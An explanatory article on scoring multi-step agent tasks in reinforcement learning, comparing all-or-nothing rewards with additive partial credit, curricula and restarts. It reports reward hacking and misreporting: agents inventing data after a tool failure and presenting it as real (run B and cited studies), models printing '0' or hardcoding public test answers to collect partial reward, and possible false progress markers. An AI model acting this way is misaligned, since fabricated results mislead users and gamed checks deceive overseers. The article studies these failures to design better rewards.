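# Partial credit versus all-or-nothing rewards for dependent multi-step tasks

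## Tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to behave more as it did in its higher-scoring attempts. AI companies use this method to train agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by running programs, reading files or sending requests to other software.

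In many multi-step tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that has to report on a company's sales, for example, must first get the sales records. If it fails to get them, it can still write a report, and the people who design its training must decide how to score that report. Researchers have proposed several scoring rules for such cases, and the rules encourage quite different behavior when an early step fails.

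### How scores change a model

In each round of training, the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, scores every rollout. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the actions in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

Training on such tasks can involve many long rollouts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on an agent model with about a trillion parameters, describes training steps of 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts per step. Each rollout was roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Most of that length comes from repeated turns in which the agent acts and sees the result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training methods assign credit, puts the usual length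 of such a rollout at 10 to more than 100 turns.

To decide which rollouts count as "better", most current systems compare them with each other. This is group-relative training, and its best-known form is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. Suppose the model makes *G* rollouts of one task and the verifier gives them rewards *R*₁ to *R*_G. The advantage of rollout *i* is

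*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A positive advantage means that the rollout beat the group's average, and training makes its actions more likely. A negative advantage has the opposite effect.

Here is the formula at work on five different groups of four rollouts:

| Rewards of the four rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
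|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1 |
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

When all four rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. (The denominator is zero too, so programmers usually add a tiny constant to it, as in the version of the formula in *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026).) The group's rewards then have no effect on the model. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the model has no success to imitate when every attempt fails, and no failure to move away from when every attempt succeeds. They proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update from a group is proportional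 to σ, so an evenly split group has the most effect.

Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Many trainers discard such groups and sample more, a method that *DAPO* (2025) set out and Xiaomi's team also uses. In a run on mathematics problems described in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), this filter removed 60.7% of the groups.

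In the last two rows of the table, a reward of 0.4 earns a negative advantage in one group and a strongly positive one in the other, because the advantage depends on how a rollout's reward compares with the rest of its group. Giving a flawed rollout partial credit therefore doesn't determine whether training will encourage or discourage it. Dividing by σ also gives a lone 0.4 among zeros exactly the same advantage as a lone 1 among zeros. Some trainers leave the division out, as *MiMo-V2.6* does for most of its coding tasks. Without the division, the lone full success would get +0.75 and the lone 0.4 only +0.30.

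The basic form of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Zhang points out that if one bad tool call early in an agent's rollout spoils the result, training penalizes the many sound actions that came later just as heavily as the bad call. Likewise, if a rollout scores well despite one bad action, training makes that action more likely along with the good ones.

### Subgoals, prerequisites and dependency graphs

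A subgoal is a part of a task that a verifier can check separately, such as fetching a file or passing one test. Trainers already divide tasks into subgoals. For office-style work, Xiaomi's team splits task completion into small yes-or-no items. Code checks the items with a definite answer, such as a value in a database, and a language model judges the more open-ended ones.

Some subgoals stand on their own, while others have value only if an earlier subgoal has actually been met. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent shopping online for a lotion of a certain size and scent, within a price limit. If the agent picks body wash by mistake, the right size and scent no longer matter. The price limit is a separate requirement, which the agent may still have met.

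A dependency graph shows these relations as a diagram, with a point for each subgoal and an arrow from each prerequisite to the subgoals that need it. "Upstream" means earlier in the graph and "downstream" means later. In the shopping example, arrows run from product type to size and from product type to scent, while price has no arrows. Meeting a prerequisite does not guarantee that the subgoals downstream of it are met, so each needs its own evidence, as Chen and colleagues stress. Problems arise when a downstream subgoal passes its own check even though its prerequisite is broken.

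Crafter, a simple survival game that researchers use to test agents, has 22 achievements, and many require others first. For example, *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) lists a wood pickaxe as a requirement for collecting coal. The game gives one point the first time an agent unlocks each achievement in an episode, according to *CrafterDojo* (2025). A trainer can add up those points without checking the order, because the game's rules prevent an agent from collecting coal without the pickaxe. Office work, research and programming have few such barriers, so an agent can write up an analysis of data it never had.

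So the trainer has to decide how much credit to give later work once its prerequisite has failed, whereas in Crafter the game's rules settle this.

There is no agreed way to give partial credit when later steps depend on earlier ones, and two papers from October 2026 take opposite approaches. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) train agents on long tasks in simulated households and apps, where an agent must, for instance, find an object before picking it up. They reward failed rollouts for the subgoals they reached, but treat those subgoals as an unordered checklist, ignoring the dependencies for simplicity. Chen and colleagues build their whole reward around the dependencies, reasoning that work built on an uncorrected mistake is wasted while independent work remains valid.

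### The running example

One invented task will serve for comparing the scoring rules. An agent in a company's office receives an instruction to produce a sales forecast and, while it is at it, to bring a list of installed software up to date. The task has five subgoals of equal weight:

1. Fetch the sales records from the company's database.
2. Clean the records, for example by removing duplicates and fixing dates.
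3. Fit a forecast to the cleaned records.
4. Write the report on the forecast.
5. Update the software list.

Subgoals 1 to 4 form a chain, with an arrow from each to the next. Subgoal 5 has no arrows because listing software doesn't require sales records.

Now consider four runs of this task.

| Subgoal | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch records | Succeeds | Fails; agent invents records | Fails; agent reports the failure | Succeeds |
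| 2. Clean records | Correct | Competent work on invented records | Not attempted | Honest mistake |
| 3. Fit forecast | Correct | Competent work on invented records | Not attempted | Competent work on badly cleaned records |
| 4. Write report | Correct | Competent work on invented records | Not attempted | Competent work on badly cleaned records |
| 5. Update software list | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

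In run A every step succeeds. In run B the agent's database login fails. The agent makes up a file of plausible monthly figures with the right column names, then cleans it, fits a forecast and produces a tidy report, without mentioning where the figures came from. It also updates the software list. In run C the login fails again, but the agent updates the software list, tells the user that it could not get the sales records and so has no forecast, and stops. In run D the fetch works, but the agent misreads a column during cleaning and counts refunds as sales without noticing. The forecasting method is sound and the report describes the results faithfully, but the numbers are wrong.

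These runs have real counterparts. *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025) describes a climate research system that also gets data, computes and reports, and in one case a connection error during the download prevented all the later steps. *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers, found agents submitting correctly formatted output files with fabricated data, as in run B. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents. Depending on the model, 6–26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer and 18–55% in an honest failure like run C. The wrong answers include some from agents that didn't notice their data was incomplete, so some of those runs probably look more like run D than run B. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for an analysis that, like run D, finishes without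 an error message but is wrong.

Runs A, B and D leave the same set of files, so a verifier that only checks that each file exists and has the right format cannot tell them apart. Telling B from D is even harder, because both reports rest on bad numbers and differ in how those numbers became bad. Run C's most useful output, apart from the software list, is the message that the records were unavailable, but none of the five subgoals covers that message.

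### Two pulls on the trainer

The trainer wants the model to learn from attempts that went partly right. In run D the agent got the data, chose a sensible forecasting method and explained the results clearly, all of which is worth repeating. If the whole rollout gets a low score, training makes those actions less likely along with the one mistake. On long tasks, where full success may be rare, rewarding only full success can also leave group after group with all-zero rewards. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for rewarding subgoals. Chen and colleagues similarly object that when only the final result is rewarded, every step of a failed attempt has the same zero return, even if it made progress.

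The trainer also does not want to reward worthless work. A forecast based on invented records is useless to a sales manager, and it does harm if the manager uses it to order stock. Doing the later steps well does not help, and may make the report more convincing. Because the whole rollout shares one advantage, any credit that run B earns for its cleaning and its prose also goes to the step where the agent made up the figures. If runs B and C are in the same group and B scores higher, training favors inventing records over admitting that they are missing.

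School and university examiners sometimes withhold credit for work that follows a mistake and sometimes award it. The English exam board AQA's (2014) mark scheme for a school mathematics paper includes both "dependent" marks, which a candidate can get only by earning an earlier mark, and "follow through" marks, which reward correct working after a mistake in an earlier step. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* calls the second practice "error carried forward". Under marking guidance from the University of Glasgow, markers should follow through after a minor slip, such as one in arithmetic, but not after a major error or one that significantly changes a later part of the question.

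The number of refunds would determine which side of Glasgow's line run D falls on. The rule helps less with run B, because a marker who follows through assumes that the candidate got the wrong value by mistake. A reward also directly changes what the model will do the next time a database rejects its login, whereas an exam mark mainly records what a candidate managed on the day.

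## All-or-nothing rewards

The simplest scoring rule gives a rollout full reward if the whole task succeeds and nothing otherwise. Let *g*ᵢ be 1 if the agent has truly met subgoal *i*, and 0 if not. For a task with *n* subgoals, the reward is

*R* = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₙ

so one failed subgoal brings the whole reward to zero. Many verifiers check only the final result, which comes to the same thing as long as no rollout can get the result right with a broken step behind it.

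Run A of the sales forecast gets 1, and runs B, C and D get 0. To score them this way, the verifier has to do more than check that files exist. It might compare each forecast with one the trainer has computed from the real sales records, which would expose the invented figures in run B and the miscounted refunds in run D.

Trainers like all-or-nothing rewards because they depend only on reaching the goal. An agent can't raise its score by completing easy subgoals alone, and work that follows a failed prerequisite earns nothing. These rewards are also easy to apply. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, point out that scoring each reasoning step takes skilled annotators, while scoring the outcome takes only the correct answer. An agent's steps may be hard to judge at all. Zhang examined 42 papers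 on credit assignment in full and found that 32 propose methods for handling steps whose correctness is unknown or can only be estimated.

However, the rule gives runs B and C the same reward. If the four runs form one group, A has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, so training discourages admitting that the records are missing as strongly as it discourages inventing them. If the verifier is sometimes fooled, run B earns more than run C on average, because an invented report can earn a 1 and an honest admission cannot.

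### The cost on long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened at the other steps. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, and a group of *G* rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*G*. Here are the results for *p* = 90% and *G* = 16, the group size that Xiaomi's team used:

| Steps in the task | Chance that a rollout succeeds | Chance that all 16 rollouts fail |
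|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 13% |
| 30 | 4% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.96% |

On the fifty-step task, about 92% of groups consist of sixteen zeros, and the model learns nothing from them. One success would take 194 rollouts on average. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal. At 99% reliability per step, the same agent would finish the fifty steps about 60% of the time.

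Real agents can do better than this formula predicts because they sometimes notice and repair mistakes, but they can also do worse on long tasks. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined grade-school word problems into chains. Their model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 39% of five-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 4%. They attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

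Groups without a success are common in practice too. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters made 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics collection and got at least one correct answer on fewer than half of the problems. *CRPS* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes groups of agent attempts that collapse to nearly all failures early in training. Many trainers discard groups without a success, which saves computation but removes the hardest tasks from training.

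When a group does contain a success, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. If one of sixteen rollouts succeeds, that advantage is +3.87 for the success and −0.26 for each failure. Training therefore discourages even the correct update of the software list in runs B, C and D. Over many groups, training should still favor good steps because they appear more often in successes, but this averaging is slow when successes are rare.

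In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent alongside a critic, a model that predicts the final reward from each point in a rollout. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within a rollout. If the critic is roughly right, the agent's expected reward changes mostly from one turn to the next, and a single advantage for the whole rollout cannot reflect those changes.

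### Easier tasks first, and chains of solved problems

Trainers can keep the all-or-nothing rule and use a curriculum, which starts with tasks that the model sometimes solves and moves to harder ones as it improves. For the sales forecast, the agent could first learn to fetch the records, then to fetch and clean them, and so on up to the full task, with a reward of 1 or 0 at every stage.

Motwani and colleagues built such a curriculum from their chained problems. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet, and the amount the buyer still needs becomes the number of pages in a letter. The verifier checks only the last answer. Each answer feeds into the next problem, so an early mistake normally makes the last answer wrong. They trained the model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, for 200 steps at each length. They compared this with training on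 single problems only, on a random mix of lengths, and on five-problem chains only, each with the same amount of computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
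| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Curriculum, lengths 1 to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum works because each stage raises the success rate on the next. Training on chains of up to four problems raised accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.2% before the model had trained on any of that length, though it still failed about nine in ten. If all the chains were equally hard, that improvement would cut the share of 16-attempt groups in which every attempt fails from about 56% to 21%. Accuracy on a harder competition, AIME 2024, also rose from 5.1% to 10.5%.

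Motwani and colleagues also analyzed a simplified mathematical model of the process. In it, the ratio of signal to noise in an update is proportional to *N* × *s*, where *N* is the number of rollouts and *s* is the chance of success. Since *s* shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, the number of rollouts for a useful update grows exponentially. With a curriculum, the trainer moves on only when the model has nearly mastered the current length, so *s* stays high and the number grows only in proportion to the length. (Rewards for each correct step up to the first error give the same saving in their analysis.)

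Adding easy tasks to hard ones can backfire. Qu and colleagues collected problems that their model had failed in all of 128 attempts. After training on 256 of these alone, the model solved them in 13.6% of attempts. This fell to 8.2% when 256 easier problems were added to the training mix, and to 2.2% with 1,000. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of problems where it earns none. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one far more than a closely related one did. The random mix in the table above also did badly. Easy tasks therefore seem to help most when they are parts of the hard task and come before it.

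### Starting from a valid intermediate state

A curriculum that begins with the early steps gives the agent no practice at the later ones until it can reach them. Trainers can avoid this by starting some rollouts partway through the task, with the earlier steps already done correctly. In the running example, the trainer would put a correctly cleaned file of real sales records in the agent's workspace and ask for the forecast and the report. Once the agent does these well, the trainer moves the start back to the uncleaned records, and finally to the empty workspace.

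Restarting rollouts from sound records teaches the downstream skills without rewarding work that builds on faulty earlier steps. The forecasting in run D earns nothing, but the same method earns a 1 when the agent applies it to sound records. The agent in a restarted rollout also has no reason to invent figures, because it already has the real ones. The final rollouts from the empty workspace are still necessary, because an agent that always receives good data doesn't practice obtaining data or noticing when it is bad.

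The idea came to language models from games and robotics. According to *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), an earlier method, Backplay, started episodes at late states of a demonstration and moved the start backward during training. Robotics researchers still use such restarts. In *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, Wong (2026) started a simulated robot arm at whichever stage it was failing, without changing the reward. Success rose from 36.3% to 99.0% on a lifting task, but only from 91.0% to 93.2% on a factory task that the arm already did well.

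Xi and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024. They cut correct worked solutions at five or six points and had the model continue from there, with a reward based on the final answer. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a mix of all the starting points throughout, averaged 65.6% on eight reasoning tasks, against 61.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Moving the start back in strict stages gave 62.8%, perhaps because the model overfitted to the easy early stages. Giving larger rewards for starts further from the end lowered accuracy. In mathematics, a wrong answer still earned 0.1 or 0.2 if it was a number, so the reward was not strictly all-or-nothing. Without that bonus, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 50.5% to 44.6%, about the same as the 44.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the restarts may have needed the bonus to help, at least on that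 task.

More recent work on agents does use a strict reward of 1 or 0. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Each task came with a record of a successful run. The agent started near the end of that run, and the starting point moved back three steps whenever the agent's success rate passed a threshold (60% in ALFWorld, 78% in WebShop). Once the agent could solve most tasks from the beginning, training continued from states it had reached by itself. The smaller of the paper's two models (1.5 billion parameters) completed 90.1% of the household tasks and 80.2% of the shopping tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. Moving the starting point back, without the second stage, gave 68.8% on the shopping tasks, which suggests a gain of about 12 points from restarts,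 though the GRPO figure comes from an earlier paper.

Part of the remaining gain came from scoring early and late steps separately. Du and colleagues have the model play a short opening several times, then play two continuations from each state where an opening ended. An opening's advantage is the success rate of the continuations from its end state, minus the average for all openings. A continuation's advantage is its result minus that of the other continuation from the same state.

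This scoring handles the sales forecast sensibly because it penalizes the steps that produce a bad file, not the later work based on it. Suppose eight openings lead to three states: four reach a correctly cleaned file, two reach a file with refunds counted as sales, and two reach a file of invented records. From the correct file, one continuation succeeds and one fails. From the other two files, every continuation fails. The average success rate over the eight openings is 25%, so the openings that led to the correct file get +0.25 and those that led to either bad file get −0.25. After the correct file, the successful continuation gets +1 and the failed one gets −1. All continuations from the bad files get exactly 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages competent forecasting on invented records.

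### Partial solutions and hints

In mathematics and other text-only tasks, restarting only requires pasting the beginning of a correct solution into the prompt. *QuestA* (2025) describes using this method, without changing the reward, on problems that a model otherwise never solves. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes its use in training a large production model from the Chinese company Baidu. The first part of a worked line of reasoning is added to hard problems, where all-zero groups slow learning.

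Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of a solution that let their model succeed at least once, then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. With no help at test time, the model solved 42.5% of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% after training without openings. The openings helped most when the training set also included 1,000 easy problems, raising the success rate per attempt from 2.2% to 14.0%.

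Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, took openings from correct solutions that the model itself had found through repeated sampling. They excluded the supplied text from the update, so the model gets no credit for work it didn't do. Their method reached a given training reward with half the computation of the best alternative they tried, including the cost of the sampling, and ended with more than three times the accuracy on the training problems. (The alternative first trained the model to imitate the correct solutions.)

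They also proved that a model that does as well as possible on the problems with and without these added openings also does as well as possible on the original problems. The proof assumes that the openings come from correct solutions, and that a model of the same kind could produce them. If an opening contained an error, the best way to finish from there might be something a good solver of the original problem would never do. For agents, this means that someone has to verify an intermediate state before using it as a starting point. In *Save, Load and Learn*, Li, Wang and He (2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal, and took starting points only from verified successful runs.

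The main risk with hints is that the model learns to depend on them. *Teach to Learn* (2026) reports that training on hinted problems can favor solving with hints, and recommends withdrawing the hints as the model gets better at solving problems without them. Qu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told the model to continue from the opening without restating any of it. The model got better at problems with an opening and worse at the same problems without one. They think that going back over the supplied steps connects those steps to the model's own attempts.

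### When restarts are not possible

A restart requires an environment that the trainer can return to a chosen state. This is easy with a simulator, and *SERO* (2026) describes saving a snapshot at every state an agent visits. Files on an isolated computer are also easy to restore. Live websites, other companies' services and anything that involves people are generally hard to restore, because a trainer can't unsend an email or return a busy database to an earlier state.

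Replaying the text of an earlier run does not solve this because, as Zhang stresses, it restores only what the model has read. The transcript may show a successful login even though the session has expired. The agent would then start from a prerequisite that looks met but isn't, which is what the trainer wanted to avoid.

The trainer also needs a correct state to start from. Setlur and colleagues sampled until they found a correct solution, which takes 1/*s* attempts on average if each succeeds with probability *s*. At 90% reliability per step, a fifty-step task takes an average of 194 attempts, which may be practical, but a hundred-step task takes about 38,000. When the intermediate products are files, a person can prepare them by hand, as with the cleaned sales records. Otherwise the trainer has to get a successful run from another source, such as a stronger model. Even with a successful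 run, Du and colleagues warn that progress can stall if every continuation from a new starting point fails, because all the advantages are then zero again.

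## Partial credit added up subgoal by subgoal

Additive partial credit pays for each subgoal separately and adds up the payments. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the agent's work on subgoal *i* passes its own check, and 0 if not. Each subgoal has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The reward is

*R* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

So in run B of the sales forecast, the agent earns credit for competently cleaning records that it invented. Suppose each subgoal has a weight of 0.2 and the verifier recognizes that the fetch failed. The four runs then score as follows:

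| Run | Subgoals that pass | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything succeeds | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| B: invents the records | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | +0.33 | −0.58 |
| C: reports the failure | 5 | 0.2 | −1.67 | −0.58 |
| D: honest cleaning mistake | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | +0.33 | −0.58 |

Run D now gets some credit for its sound work, as the trainer wanted. But run B gets the same credit, four times as much as run C. Training would make inventing records more likely and discourage the honest report more strongly than anything else in the group.

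The effect is worse when the login fails in every rollout, so none can turn out like run A. In a group with two rollouts like B and two like C, an all-or-nothing reward gives four zeros, and the model learns nothing. Additive credit gives an advantage of +1 to each rollout that invented the records and −1 to each that reported the failure.

### Learning from failed rollouts

Trainers accept this risk because partial credit lets a model learn from groups without a full success. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained customer-service agents to cope with tools that fail. A completed task earns up to 1. An incomplete one earns

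0.3 × (required actions that the agent took / all required actions)

Without this partial credit, 38% of the training tasks would have had no variation in reward, and so no effect on the model under group-relative training.

Two further factors lower the reward for long rollouts and for repeated calls. A completed task still earns at least 0.3 if the agent does not repeat itself, so a failed rollout can at best draw level with a slow success. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters completed 26.4% of unseen tasks with failing tools, up from 20.1%. That gain reflects the whole training method, which also included a curriculum and hints about recovering from errors. (Some of the training tasks were impossible, and the reward paid nothing for correctly stopping.)

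More direct evidence comes from agents that write machine-learning programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Each program has to import its libraries, load the data, build a model, train it and run it on the test data. A program that produces no valid entry gets −10, plus 0.1 for each of these steps it reached. A program that produces a valid entry gets its contest score, which is generally between −1 and 1.

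On the three contests with a plotted comparison, average scores rose faster and leveled off sooner with partial credit. More training runs failed to produce any valid entry when there was no partial credit. Across all 12 contests, the trained model did 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model used without further training.

Yang and colleagues measure how far a program got by having a separate, frozen copy of the original model add print statements to it, such as one that prints "loaded data" after the loading step. A scoring program then searches the output for these markers. If the agent in training wrote the markers itself, it could earn the credit by printing them without doing the work. Using a separate copy removes this easiest way to cheat, but an agent that learned the exact wording could still print a false marker.

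Each of these five steps depends on the one before it, yet adding up their credit seems to have done little harm. A program that fails to load its data normally crashes when it tries to use them, so it never reaches the later markers. The programming language enforces the order, much as the game's rules do in Crafter.

In a contest to pick out the phrase that shows a tweet's sentiment, the agent rewarded only for its final score settled on code that searched the test input directly for the best phrase, without using machine learning. Yang and colleagues blame this on the lack of feedback about intermediate steps, since loading the training data correctly was hard for such a small model.

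### Models that collect the partial reward

Partial credit can hurt training when collecting it is easier than attempting the task. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write programs in less common languages. In one experiment with Lua, a program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The partial reward rose faster than the full one during training. The model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0".

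| Training reward | Solved on LiveCodeBench problems | Solved on Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for running, first attempt | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, second attempt | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The drop on LiveCodeBench could be partly chance, since two other runs with the same main settings and no partial reward scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The drop on Codeforces is much larger, and the printed zeros leave little doubt that the model had learned to collect partial reward without solving the problems.

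Printing "0" earns 0.2 every time, which can be more than a serious attempt earns on average. Suppose a serious attempt solves the problem with probability *q*, crashes with probability *k*, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer. Its expected reward is *q* + 0.2(1 − *q* − *k*), which is less than 0.2 whenever *k* is more than four times *q*. This can easily happen in a language that the model barely knows, where most of its programs crash. For example, if 10% of attempts succeed and 60% crash, the average reward is 0.16.

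Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which the model can see in the problem statement. The model was then very likely to write those tests' answers directly into its programs. The researchers dropped both partial rewards.

Luo, Tan and colleagues made the same choice for DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model released in 2025. The model earned a reward only if its program passed all the sampled tests within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this rule keeps the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* reports that for problems with many tests, the team used the 15 most challenging.

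In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) give more credit for the early stages. A program scores 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. They reasoned that many failed programs are close to working, since about a quarter of the failures they examined printed no output. In a pilot with 20 problems, the share of valid programs rose from 45% to 60%, and one program passed at least one test. This is weak evidence that the model learned to solve problems, because the reward directly gives credit for valid syntax, there was no comparison with an all-or-nothing reward, and a program that just prints "0" would score 0.6.

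The problem is older than language models. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a toy brick and stack it on another. The arm got a reward of 0.125 while its fingers were near the brick, 0.25 while it held the brick at least 3 centimeters above the table, and 1 while the bricks were stacked. (These are levels that replace one another, not amounts to add up, but they also pay for partial progress.)

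The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking. With all three rewards, it quickly learned to grasp but not to stack. It learned to stack only after the researchers added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its place.

Along the way they met several unexpected behaviors:

- The arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Flipping presumably raised that point high enough to count.
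- It held the brick and did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.
- It gripped the brick in a way that earned the reward for grasping but made stacking impossible.

Better measurement would have solved the problem of the flipped brick. The bad grip is harder to fix, because the arm had met the subgoal of lifting the brick, but in a way that was no use for the next step. When Popov and colleagues started some attempts partway through a successful run, as in the restarts described earlier, the arm learned the full task from the stacking reward alone.

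Adding up subgoals can also encourage unnecessary actions. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models to use tools in simulated banks, shops and calendars, and gave credit for each required step that a model's calls covered. Under this reward alone, an extra call might match a required step and can never lower the score. They therefore subtracted a penalty when the number of calls exceeded about one and a half times the number required.

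They also give credit for a step only if the calls for its prerequisites came earlier. This rule would not deny run B credit, because the agent did call the database before it made up the records. A call counts as a match if it uses the right tool and names the right arguments, and a separate part of the reward checks whether the call worked.

### Counting passed tests

A natural form of additive credit in programming is the share of a problem's tests that a program passes. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this pass rate with a reward given only for passing all the tests, keeping everything else the same. They trained three models for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. For one model, they repeated the comparison with RLOO, which resembles GRPO but does not divide by the standard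 deviation.

The table gives the chance that one program passes all the tests of an unseen problem, and the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and method | One program: all-tests reward | One program: pass-rate reward | Any of 16: all-tests reward | Any of 16: pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
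| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Rewarding the pass rate sped up early learning for the DeepSeek model under GRPO, but the lead disappeared as training went on. By the end, the pass-rate reward was clearly worse for Qwen3-4B on single programs and made little difference for the others. With 16 tries, the all-tests reward did better in every comparison. The DeepSeek model trained with GRPO had the same outcome under either reward on 97% of the 3,521 training problems.

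Li and colleagues tried two refinements on that model. One gave harder tests more weight, and the other used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the all-tests reward afterward. Neither gave a clear improvement.

The pass rate provided many intermediate scores. In groups whose rollouts did not all score the same, 47% of rollouts scored between 0 and 1. To test what the model learned from those scores, Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which a group contained no fully correct program and obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model. They then made one small training update from the group's pass rates and measured whether the correct solution had become more likely. Its likelihood hardly changed. Some rollouts in a group pushed the model toward the correct solution and others pushed it away, and the effects largely canceled out.

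One of their examples asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other numbers in the original grid. A brute-force program using very large numbers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program took a better approach but scored lower because of a bug. Training on the pass rate therefore favored the brute-force approach, which can never pass all the tests, over the one that needed only a small fix.

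To see how common this was, they had a language model sort the failed programs into those that needed only small fixes and those with a fundamentally unsuitable approach. In 57% of the 392 groups, at least one program with an unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while at least one that needed only small fixes had a negative advantage.

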